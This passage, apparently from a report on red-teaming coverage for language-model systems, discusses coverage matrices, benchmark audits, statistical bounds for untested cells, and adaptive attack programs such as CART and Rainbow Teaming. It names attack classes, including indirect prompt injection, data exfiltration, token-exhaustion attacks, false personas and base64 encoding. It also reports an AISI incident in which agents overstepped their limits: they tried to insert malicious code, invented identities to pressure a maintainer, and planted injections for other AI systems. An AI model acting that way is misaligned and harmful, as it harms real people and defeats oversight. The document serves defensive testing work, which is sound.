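Iyer and colleagues prefer cell coverage because the number of leaves reflects research attention, not danger. Service disruption may have few leaves only because few people have studied it. This is a good objection to the 81% figure, but weighting cells equally doesn't measure danger either. It gives image attacks that exhaust a service, for which the taxonomy has no leaves, the same weight as all 125 kinds of obfuscated jailbreak combined.

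The 81% figure also includes attacks that nobody ran. HarmBench has two methods in the cross-modal cell for harmful output, yet all 53 leaves in that cell count as covered. The last line of the table is closer to the ordinary meaning of "tested". It excludes InjecAgent and AgentDojo, whose attacks don't correspond to individual leaves.

Cell coverage depends on how the rows and columns are defined. Splitting a row or column can raise the percentage, although Iyer and colleagues say it can only lower it. If they split harmful output into two rows, and HarmBench had tested both with its four techniques, the benchmarks would reach ten of 30 cells, and coverage would rise to 33% without any new tests.

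### Problems with the audit

Data exfiltration by indirect injection has two benchmarks but no leaves because Iyer and colleagues used different rules for different benchmarks. They matched HarmBench's methods to leaves, then used each leaf's cell. They assigned the agent benchmarks to cells directly, based on the kind of attack and its goal. If they had used the first rule for every benchmark, a cell without leaves could never count as tested, and the total would be five of 24 cells.

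The benchmarks are probably right and the taxonomy incomplete. InjecAgent has 544 data-stealing cases (32 attacks combined with 17 user tasks). Damianakis and Psounis cite a real-world exploit, EchoLeak, which Microsoft confirmed could use an injection to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) adds another benchmark, ReadSecBench, which tests whether instructions planted in a software project's documentation make agents leak private data.

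The audit also covers only six public benchmarks, so "no benchmark tests this" means none of those six does. Another public benchmark, Agent Security Bench, has 1,600 cases, which include direct prompt injection and memory poisoning against agents that use tools, according to *AgentAuditor* (2025). Some of these would probably belong under hijacking by instructional attack, one of the audit's 18 untested cells. Even for service disruption, Iyer and colleagues cite a paper, BenchOverflow, that measures how plain prompts make models produce far too much text.

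Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that companies' private test suites may fill more cells. Adding benchmarks can only fill cells, so the gap they found is the largest it could be on their matrix, although they call it a lower bound on the gap in public testing.

The depth labels are also uneven, and "full" coverage can include fewer methods than "partial" coverage. AdvBench gets full credit for obfuscation with one method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, because the whole benchmark is devoted to it. HarmBench gets partial credit for instructional attacks with three methods.

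The audit is good evidence that the best-known benchmarks concentrate on harmful output and injected tool commands, but much weaker evidence that three-quarters of the matrix has no public test.

### Five reasons for an empty cell

A cell can be empty for very different reasons, and a blank space doesn't show which one applies.

| Reason | Example | What to do with the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Image attacks on a product that accepts only text | Mark it "not applicable" until the product accepts images |
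| Irrelevant to the product | Getting a model to swear when the company's policy allows swearing | Record the reason and who approved it |
| Needs a compound attack | An email that has to override the user's request and also defeat safety training | Test the mechanisms together |
| Unmeasurable with current tools | An attack that raises costs but leaves the answer correct | Keep it "untested" and add the missing measurement |
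| Overlooked | Data theft through a web page, if nobody thought to list it | Write tests |

Iyer and colleagues consider none of their 24 cells impossible. Five have no leaves, and they attribute three of these to gaps in the literature they collected. The three are data exfiltration by indirect injection, service disruption by cross-modal attack, and hijacking through model internals, which would require access to the inside of a working agent. Their collection does include cross-modal attacks that disrupt service, in which altered videos make a model produce more than 200 times as much text, but they filed these under neighbouring cells.

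The other two cells, harmful output by indirect injection and exfiltration by cross-modal attack, need compound attacks. An example of the second is an image containing a written request for the developer's hidden instructions. The image has to get past text filters, and the model has to treat the words in it as an order. Benchmarks that test one mechanism at a time will keep missing these cells, even if they test each mechanism thoroughly.

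Covering the service-disruption row is mostly a measurement problem. Iyer and colleagues cite OverThink, an attack that made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while their answers stayed correct. A judge that reads only the answer would record a failed attack. They also cite ThinkTrap, which cut a service to 1% of its normal capacity with five requests a minute. To detect such attacks, testers would have to record tokens, response times, costs and the number of users the system can still serve, since adding more prompts to HarmBench would not help.

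For most of the model-internals column, the model's developer would have to run the tests or give outside testers deeper access.

### What a cell with no successes shows

In the invented matrix, gradual escalation aimed at private data had no successes in 60 attempts. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, all 60 will fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

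*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

When the number of attempts is large, a success rate above about three divided by that number would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to prompts like those the company tested, which in practice means prompts from the same random process. It also depends on three other conditions:

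- **The attempts are independent.** If the company ran six conversations ten times each, and each conversation always ended the same way, it really has six results. The bound would be 39%.
- **The judge notices successes.** If it catches only 75% of them, the bound rises to 6.5%.
- **The attack reaches the model.** If the assistant opened the attacker's email in only 30 of 60 runs, the other 30 say nothing about its resistance, and the bound is 9.5%.

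The third condition is easy to overlook in tests of agents. He et al. record separately whether an agent retrieved the planted text, planned to act on it, called the tool and caused the harmful effect. This shows where an attack stopped. They do not treat failed attempts as proof of security. *Silent Success* (2026) reports nine similar cases from ordinary software teams, in which people drew a stronger conclusion from a check than it supported. In one, a release check passed on tests it had never run.

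The calculation gives no such bound for an attacker who searches for a working variant. Suppose one variant in a thousand works. Sixty random attempts would all fail 94% of the time, but an attacker who tried 5,000 random variants would find a working one more than 99% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal could need far fewer attempts.

On AgentDojo, Damianakis and Psounis found that a single fixed injection succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B in 10.4% of scenarios, while AutoPI, which could make hundreds of attempts at each scenario and knew the user's task, succeeded in more than 70%. They chose these conditions to favour the attacker and say that the results do not estimate the risk in ordinary use. Even so, the fixed injection's success rate was not an upper bound on what a search could achieve.

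The company can still calculate a bound for a search if it counts whole searches instead of prompts. Suppose it picks 60 tasks at random, lets the same attacking program make 500 attempts at each, and sees no successes. It can then say with 95% confidence that this program would succeed on fewer than 4.9% of such tasks within 500 attempts. A better program or a patient person might succeed on most of the tasks.

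### Combinations that single tests miss

A matrix may leave out combinations even if every column has deep tests. Suppose the company wants to combine four mechanisms, three delivery channels and two languages. That gives 24 possible combinations, but 12 well-chosen tests can include every pair: each mechanism with each channel, each mechanism in each language, and each channel in each language.

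Software testers call this two-way coverage and the set of tests a covering array. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures depend on only a few factors at once. If an attack needs one particular combination of mechanism, channel and language, the 12 tests have an even chance of leaving it out. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. *STELLAR* (2026), which tests applications built on language models, calls a full matrix infeasible with that many features, so it compares its method with four-way sampling.

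Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured the added effect of combining changes to a model's input, although no attacker was involved. They asked four models questions about images after degrading the image, the question or both. Each question had 40 tests with one change and 400 with two, such as a slightly blurred photograph and a question with typing errors.

Two Qwen models failed at least one combined test on 26% to 29% of the questions where they passed all 40 single tests. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so an average would have hidden the problem. About 90% of the failed tests failed again when repeated, so random variation can't explain most of the result.

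Passing the most severe combinations was not enough either. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11% to 14% still failed on some other combination. Wan and Wang also compared ways of spending 25 tests per question:

| How the researchers chose the 25 tests | Share of vulnerable questions found (Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| Combinations that had caused trouble for other models | About 80% |
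| Most severe combinations first | 65–68% |
| Covering arrays for pairs of factors | 53–57% |

The covering arrays guaranteed the most systematic coverage of the three but found the fewest vulnerable questions. The study tested small models on questions about pictures, so the percentages don't carry over to jailbreaks. But it is a good reason not to assume a model is safe against a combination of techniques because each one failed separately, especially since many real attacks use several.

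### The objection that coverage misleads

A manager who sees "9 of 12 cells" may ask for 12 of 12. The quickest way to comply is to make one easy attempt in each empty cell. Coverage would then be 100%, but the three new results would be almost worthless. Critics of coverage worry that a measure useful for finding gaps becomes a target people can meet without improving security.

The best-known evidence on coverage comes from ordinary software. *Silent Success* summarises a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes of 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. Larger suites tend to cover more code and find more faults, so the researchers controlled for size. The remaining correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate, and they concluded that coverage should not be a quality target. A red team that fills more cells could also find more weaknesses just because it made more attempts.

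Other studies are more favorable to coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes used faults that researchers had inserted, while Kochhar and colleagues used the history of two real systems. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Kochhar and colleagues found a moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in one system and a strong one in the other. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) reports that Namin and Andrews found both size and coverage to matter.

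*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), a replication, helps explain why the results differ. Among test suites written by the same language model, the correlation between coverage and finding real bugs was typically below 0.2. It was stronger across same-sized suites from different models. If red-teaming works similarly, a large difference in coverage between two teams could be informative, but a rise from 75% to 80% within one team would mean little.

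What the tests check also matters. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between test effectiveness and the number of assertions, the statements that check a program's results. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) cites advice to improve these checks along with coverage. In a coverage matrix, the judge checks the results, so covering a new cell adds very little if the judge can't recognise a successful attack there.

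Damianakis and Psounis cite evidence that training on a wider range of jailbreak skills makes models more resistant to unseen attacks, even when the amount of training data stays the same. They also describe a comparison from the ASPIRE work. A search that only exploited known weaknesses succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. The first search looks better on success rate alone, but it found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities.

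The same work tested three defences. PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate the most but removed fewer of the distinct vulnerabilities than MELON did (12.5% compared with 18.8%). None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

The objection is therefore right about coverage as a target, but it doesn't justify ignoring gaps. An untested cell reliably shows that the company has no evidence there, but a tested cell shows very little until the reader knows how many attempts the company made, how strong the attacker was and how well the judge worked. The company can make the coverage percentage harder to game by requiring a minimum number of attempts before a cell counts and by publishing the number of attempts beside the percentage. With a minimum of 60 attempts, only six of the twelve cells in the invented matrix would count, and coverage would fall from 75% to 50%.

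### Failures with no attacker

All the cells so far cover attacks on the model. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a serious failure that happened without an attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

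In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

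No column in the email company's matrix fits this incident, because nobody had used fiction, a cipher or a planted instruction to make the agent misbehave. The agent did plant prompt injections for other AI systems to find, but the indirect-injection column records only attacks on the system under test. Iyer and colleagues' matrix would exclude the incident by design, because they told their extraction model to ignore failures that no adversary had deliberately triggered.

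One part of the incident is harder to classify. An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left. Outside content influenced those later agents, much as in an injection, but no hostile person had written it.

A column for plain requests, like the one that would hold Microsoft's findings about ordinary users, could at least record that the failure happened, but not why. AISI attributes the behaviour to several conditions: the agents pursued the goal persistently, the task was hard, internet access was open, and nobody had told them to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions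 they needed.

A separate table for such failures could use unsanctioned actions as rows, such as deceiving a person or using someone else's account. The columns could be working conditions, such as whether the task has a permitted solution and whether the run has explicit limits. Each cell would record how many complete runs included the action. The company should run these tests in a closed environment with simulated people and websites, since AISI's experience shows what can happen on the open internet.

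Counting runs matters because one run can contain many actions. AISI's figures imply that nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are not reliable failure rates for either model, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

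The zero-success bound works better for these failures than for attacks, because no outsider is searching for the worst case. If 300 independent runs on typical tasks include no unsanctioned action, the company can estimate that the rate for similar tasks is below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, an assistant that handles 10,000 tasks a day would still take an unsanctioned action in about 100 of them.

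## Deciding what to test next

A team whose matrix has both untested cells and known weaknesses has to choose which to test next. The email company's original matrix has three untested cells, and in another cell 11 of 50 attempts to get private data by indirect prompt injection succeeded. Testing an empty cell could reveal a problem nobody suspected, while further tests in the weak cell could show which variants work and what they have in common, which would help a developer fix the weakness.

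A few tests can find a large weakness in an empty cell but will often miss a small one. If an attack works half the time, five independent tests have a 97% chance of at least one success, but that chance falls to 23% if the attack works one time in twenty.

Repeating similar tests in the weak cell soon stops changing decisions. Going from 11 successes in 50 attempts to 44 in 200 would narrow the 95% confidence interval from 13–35% to 17–28%, but the company would have to fix the assistant either way. Tests there are more useful if they cover new variants or are run after the fix.

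### A budget of 240 tests

Suppose the company has added a row for abusive replies and two columns, one for instructions that the assistant saves in its memory and one for instructions inside images. The matrix now has 24 cells, 15 of them untested, and the company can afford 240 tests. It gives every cell five tests, which uses 120, and divides the other 120 according to three scores:

- **Severity** is 3 for self-harm, 2 for fraud and private data, and 1 for abusive replies.
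- **Exposure** is 2 if anyone who can send the user an email could try the attack, and 1 if only the user could.
- **Uncertainty** is 2 if the cell had no tests before this round, and 1 if it had some.

The company multiplies the three scores for each cell and divides the extra tests among the 24 cells in proportion to the products. The products happen to add up to 120, the number of extra tests, so each point is worth one test. Self-harm through an image scores 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, so it gets 12 extra tests, for a total of 17.

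| Hazard category | Fictional framing | Encoded text | Gradual escalation | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoned memory | Instructions in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with fraud | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 8 | 11 | 8 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Disclosure of private data | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Abusive replies | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a mild harm that few people could cause doesn't get many tests just because it is untested. The rule still strongly favours gaps, giving 96 of the 120 extra tests to the 15 empty cells. The weak cell for private data and indirect prompt injection gets only nine tests, because the formula doesn't include how often past attacks succeeded. That makes sense if a developer is already working on a fix and the company has set aside other tests to check it. If nobody knows why the attack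 works, nine tests are probably too few.

The uncertainty score is also crude. It is the same for a cell with ten attempts from September 2025 as for one with 200 attempts from March 2026. A finer scale could account for the number and age of earlier tests. Whatever scale the company uses, it should set the scores before seeing any results, since changing a severity score from 2 to 3 raises that row's weight by half.

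This round can only find large weaknesses. If all 17 attempts in a cell fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still 16%, and for a cell with seven attempts it is 35%. Under the stricter rule that a cell needs 60 attempts to count as covered, the whole budget would fill only four empty cells.

The company could also wait for the first 120 results before assigning the rest. If three of five attempts succeeded in a cell that had looked unimportant, the company could assign more of the remaining tests there. Some automated red-teaming programs make this decision after every test.

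### How CART chooses its tests

Zhang and colleagues described a program called Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming (CART) in September 2026. A language model called the Challenger writes each test for the Target, which can be a chatbot or an agent with simulated tools. A third model, the Judge, decides whether the Target's response is a failure.

Zhang and colleagues use their matrix of twelve risks by nine capabilities to ensure that the first tests cover every risk row, to find cells with few or no tests, and to see whether a model's failures come from one capability or several.

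The twelve attack strategies are in a separate list. Some scan broadly, start from known cases, or follow up on earlier failures. Others pressure the model with urgency or false authority, target agents' tools, or spread an attack over several steps.

Each round has seven steps:

1. CART reads the counts, scores and recent evidence from earlier rounds.
2. It chooses a risk and a strategy.
3. If a suitable published case exists, such as a benchmark prompt, it retrieves the case as a starting point.
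4. The Challenger writes a new test, which has to differ from recent ones in features such as language, setting or format.
5. The Target answers or acts.
6. The Judge decides whether the Target failed and scores the failure.
7. CART calculates a risk score and saves the full record for the next round.

The program first tests each of the twelve risks once. It then runs more tests on risks that have produced failures. In the experiments, about one test in four was reserved for a known case, regardless of earlier results.

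The risk score for a failure combines four of the Judge's ratings:

risk score = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × breadth of impact + 0.20 × reproducibility + 0.20 × (5 × confidence).

Severity, breadth and reproducibility run from 1 to 5, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. A failure with severity 4, breadth 3, reproducibility 4 and confidence 0.9 has a risk score of 3.85. A response that isn't a failure scores zero. The weakness score for a risk is the average risk score over all its tests, so this failure and three harmless responses would give about 0.96.

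CART chooses which risk to test by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing tests between promising options and little-known ones. For a risk with *f* failures in *n* tests, the program draws a random number θ from a beta distribution, which describes the failure rates that are plausible given those results:

θ ~ Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1).

It then tests the risk with the highest draw. Suppose risk A has failed three of four tests, risk B has passed its only test, and risk C has passed all 20. In a direct comparison, B would beat A in one draw out of seven, while C would beat A in about one out of 3,000. It still tests B occasionally because one pass is weak evidence, but it almost never tests C.

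The formula uses the number of failures but not their severity, so a risk that often produces trivial failures can get more tests than one that occasionally produces a disaster. The company's budget accounted for severity but not past success.

CART also samples risks rather than cells, so it can test a row many times without testing every capability in it. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds against Claude Opus 4.8 using cases from three public benchmarks, and their table has no result for that model's self-correction. A team that needs every cell filled would have to set its own minimum number of tests per cell, such as the five in the company's budget.

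### CART and static replay

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with static replay, which sends stored prompts unchanged. They tested seven models on three collections of cases: frontier risks, public benchmarks of harmful requests, and attacks on agents. Every model with a baseline had a higher failure rate and average risk score under CART. On the harmful-request benchmarks, for example, GLM-5.2's failure rate was 15.07 percentage points higher with CART. The gap was largest for agents, where static replay found almost no failures.

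Zhang and colleagues also tried all 49 pairings of seven Challengers and seven Judges against one target, Kimi K2.6. CART's failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%, compared with 0% to 5.5% for static replay under the same Judges. CART's average rate was 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview writing the tests and 57.8% with GPT-5.5. They attribute 73.9% of the variation to the Challenger and 5.6% to the Judge. The rest depends on the pairing, though some of it could be chance because they ran each pairing only once.

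The evidence is weaker for individual capabilities. Three capabilities have results for all seven models under both methods, which gives 21 comparisons. CART's average risk score was higher in 13 and lower in eight.

| Target and capability | Static replay | CART |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, judgement in specialised fields | 0.525 | 3.072 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, following instructions | 0.071 | 1.600 |
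| GLM-5.2, use of tools | 0.114 | 1.167 |
| Kimi K2.6, following instructions | 0.518 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, use of tools | 0.264 | 0.000 |

Part of CART's overall advantage over static replay may therefore come from testing capabilities that the stored prompts rarely exercised. CART also counts hallucination and excessive refusal as failures, and both had high failure rates in the tests that started from harmful-request benchmarks, so the increase in failures is not only an increase in successful jailbreaks.

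To check the Judge, Zhang and colleagues had six other models review 282 of its verdicts, and the reviewers agreed 98.9% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because all the reviewers were language models and the prompt that asked for their independent verdict also contained the Judge's.

Zhang and colleagues warn that CART's failure rates describe what a search found and do not estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. In one 99-round run, the initial sweep found no failures, and the first appeared in round 13. CART ran 58 of the 87 tests after the sweep on the two weakest risks. Suppose those two fail 40% of the time and the other ten fail 2% of the time. The overall failure rate would be about 27% with two-thirds of the tests on the weak pair, and about 8% with the tests divided equally among all twelve risks. Neither figure would match the rate among customers unless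 their requests had the same mix of risks as the tests.

A stable average failure rate can be misleading because results may still vary widely between Judges. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the average failure rate against Kimi K2.6 rose only from 57.73% to 57.83% between 225 and 285 tests, but the final rates ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the Judge.

A company that compares successive models can best use a program like CART to find new attacks. It should measure the trend across models with frozen and fresh test sets that have a fixed number of tests per cell. If it included CART's results in those success rates, a model with one weakness that yields many successful attacks could look much worse than a model with several weaknesses that CART had not found.

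### Rainbow Teaming and rewards for coverage

An earlier method uses the matrix itself to guide the search. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searched for the most effective prompt in each of the 100 cells of a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles.

The program picks an existing prompt at random and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt for that cell, changing first the risk and then the attack style. If the new prompt differs enough from the original, the program sends it to the target. A judge compares the target's response to the new prompt with its response to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt led to the more harmful response.

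Prompts can spread from one cell to another this way. A role-play that gets help with planning a crime may need only small changes to get help with hacking. When Samvelyan and colleagues made the program ignore old prompts or rewrite them only within the same cell, it found fewer successful attacks.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024. The percentages also measure something different from the success rates in the company's matrix, because each stored prompt is the best of about 20 tried for its cell. If each of those 20 had a 12% chance of working, about 92% of cells would still have a working prompt.

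Samvelyan and colleagues chose the grid's categories in advance, so the program can't discover an attack style that has no column. The program also labels each prompt by the cell it was generated for, without checking the finished text, so some prompts may be in the wrong column.

Keeping one prompt per cell also discards other attacks that work. A developer might block the stored prompt and think the cell is safe when a discarded prompt would still succeed. *RainbowPlus* (2025) instead keeps every prompt that meets its standard. This is probably the better design for a coverage matrix, since a developer can learn more from several different successful attacks.

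Other researchers have added coverage to the reward used to train an attacking model. In a student project for a Stanford course, the attacker received a bonus for its first success in each cell of the same 10-by-10 grid. Without the bonus, it succeeded in 91.4% of test conversations but in only 24 cells, and two cells accounted for 64% of its successes. Combining the bonus with a penalty for returning to cells where attacks already worked reliably gave the widest coverage, 32 cells, with an 85.6% success rate. A smaller bonus with the same penalty gave the highest success rate, 94.6%, but covered only 13 cells.

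The students ran each setting once, with small models, and training collapsed in some settings. Their results are weak evidence for any particular reward, but they clearly show that an attacker can have a very high success rate while finding attacks in only a small part of the matrix.

### 674 attacks from three attack types

Most of a large test set can also fall into a few attack classes. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an AI agent from their company, Dreadnode, that plans and runs attacks after an operator states a goal in ordinary language. The agent can choose from more than 45 attacks, 450 prompt transformations and 130 scoring methods.

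Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that, in the published case study, the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 harmful goals and succeeded about 85% of the time, but they used only three attack types and five transformation variants. Those allow at most 15 pairings, compared with more than 20,000 in the full catalogue.

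There may be even fewer attack classes. Dreadnode's Tree of Attacks with Pruning and Graph of Attacks with Pruning are search methods, so a matrix that sorts finished prompts by mechanism could put many of their results in the same column. Dividing the 674 attempts evenly would have given each of the email company's 24 cells about 28 tests.

The run still found serious weaknesses. Prompts that gave the model a false persona succeeded every time, and prompts in base64 succeeded 75% of the time. These figures come from the vendor, and Help Net Security points out that Llama Scout dates from April 2025, so they are weak evidence about current frontier models. A full assessment with every attack type would take days. Dreadnode claims the agent does weeks of work in hours, but it hasn't formally compared the agent with expert human testers, so the claim doesn't show that the results are equally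 good.

The attacking model can also create gaps. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that well-aligned models sometimes refuse to plan legitimate tests, especially on self-harm and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For this reason, Dreadnode used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge. If the attacking agent refuses, the company should record the cell as untested, because the target never received an attack and the rows for the most severe harms could otherwise look the safest.

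### From test results to decisions

Public guidance on how organisations should use red-team results is more detailed than companies' accounts of how they actually use them. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, recommends an eight-phase process: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers models, applications and agents, and calls for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

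A coverage matrix fits most naturally into the mapping phase. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, testers following the July draft chart every point where an attacker can reach the system, then apply known threat taxonomies to that map to make a test plan. For the email assistant, the map would include incoming mail, attachments, saved memories and tools. The company could then see, for instance, that it had tested a fake system message in an email but never in an attachment.

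Testing an empty cell may require a specialist the team doesn't have. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced an External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. Microsoft says it has given unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents. It is also building a network of outside specialists in attack classes, languages, cultures and technical fields that its own staff may not fully cover.

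That announcement describes what Microsoft has funded and plans to do, but it does not show that Microsoft assigns these people from a matrix or that the programme has found more weaknesses. Microsoft's earlier guidance recommends using automated tools to run more tests while keeping people involved, partly because judging how a chatbot treats a distressed user takes emotional intelligence. A matrix would make it easier to assign people to tests if each empty cell recorded the expertise needed to test it. For example, a cell for self-harm in an uncommon language might need both a native speaker and a clinician.

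The OWASP AI Exchange guide recommends setting minimum coverage before testing starts, including which parts of the system to test, how deeply and with how many inputs. It says to run the tests at least before each deployment, using the same model, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product. Under its criteria, a system fails when the harm is too severe to accept given how likely the attack is. The guide also warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes.

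The email company could turn this into a rule that every self-harm cell needs 60 attempts on the version it plans to release, with no successes. Under the usual assumptions, this would put an upper bound of 4.9% on the success rate in each cell. The six cells would take 360 tests, which is more than the whole budget in the earlier example. A release condition therefore needs its own budget, because the few tests per cell that the company uses to look for gaps aren't enough to meet it.

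A company should check automated priority scores before using them to block or allow a release. CART gives its highest priority to failures with a risk score of at least 4.2 out of 5, but in chatbot tests its Judge is told to rate reproducibility from a single response. The company should measure reproducibility directly by rerunning the attack several times.

**Retesting after fixes.** OWASP AI Exchange's general procedure ends with retesting. NeuralTrust says the draft manual also pairs each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it, and turns successful attacks into regression tests, which run automatically whenever developers change the software. These tests catch old flaws that return, but a set made only of attacks that once worked can make the model look more resistant than it is.

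After fixing the weak cell, the company should run the old prompts, fresh variants of the same attack and some harmless requests. If successes among fresh variants fell from 11 in 50 to 2 in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in the success rate would be about 5 to 31 percentage points. This would be good evidence that the fix helped, though it would leave uncertain how much. If the assistant now refused ordinary emails too, the fix would need more work.

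The company should also retest the complete product. Japan AISI, a public institute, recommends in its red-teaming guide that testers start with individual prompts and then test the entire system. The matrix should record the two results separately, because a model may resist a prompt while the product still leaks data through a tool.

Comparing two suppliers' models requires the same matched conditions as comparing successive versions of one model. CART's results are a reason not to compare suppliers through separate adaptive searches, because the search takes a different path for each model. The results also don't support a single ranking, because Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest measured risk on the frontier cases, but its failure rate rose substantially when the tests started from harmful-request benchmarks. A buyer should compare the matrix rows and columns that matter for its own product.

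The same care applies when comparing companies that sell red-teaming. OWASP publishes separate criteria for evaluating these companies and their tools. If one provider reports a failure rate of 13% and another reports 58%, the second may just have a stronger attacker, as happened when GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini as CART's Challenger. A buyer could ask both providers to test the same older model before comparing their results on a new one.

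**Supporting audits.** An auditor needs to trace a number in a cell back to the tests behind it. CART's saved records allow this and show where each test came from. In one run of 41 tests, four started from a benchmark case and the Challenger created the other 37 without one. An auditor may want to weigh those four results differently, because a model may have seen public benchmark prompts during training.

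Dreadnode says its software automatically classifies findings by severity and maps them to OWASP's Top 10, MITRE ATLAS and a NIST risk framework. These labels make reports easier to search, but they don't establish that a finding is real or that the testing was broad. Help Net Security warns that people can easily mistake a dashboard with 232 critical findings and automatic compliance labels for security. An auditor should also ask how many matrix cells those findings came from, which cells the company left out, and who accepted the remaining risk.
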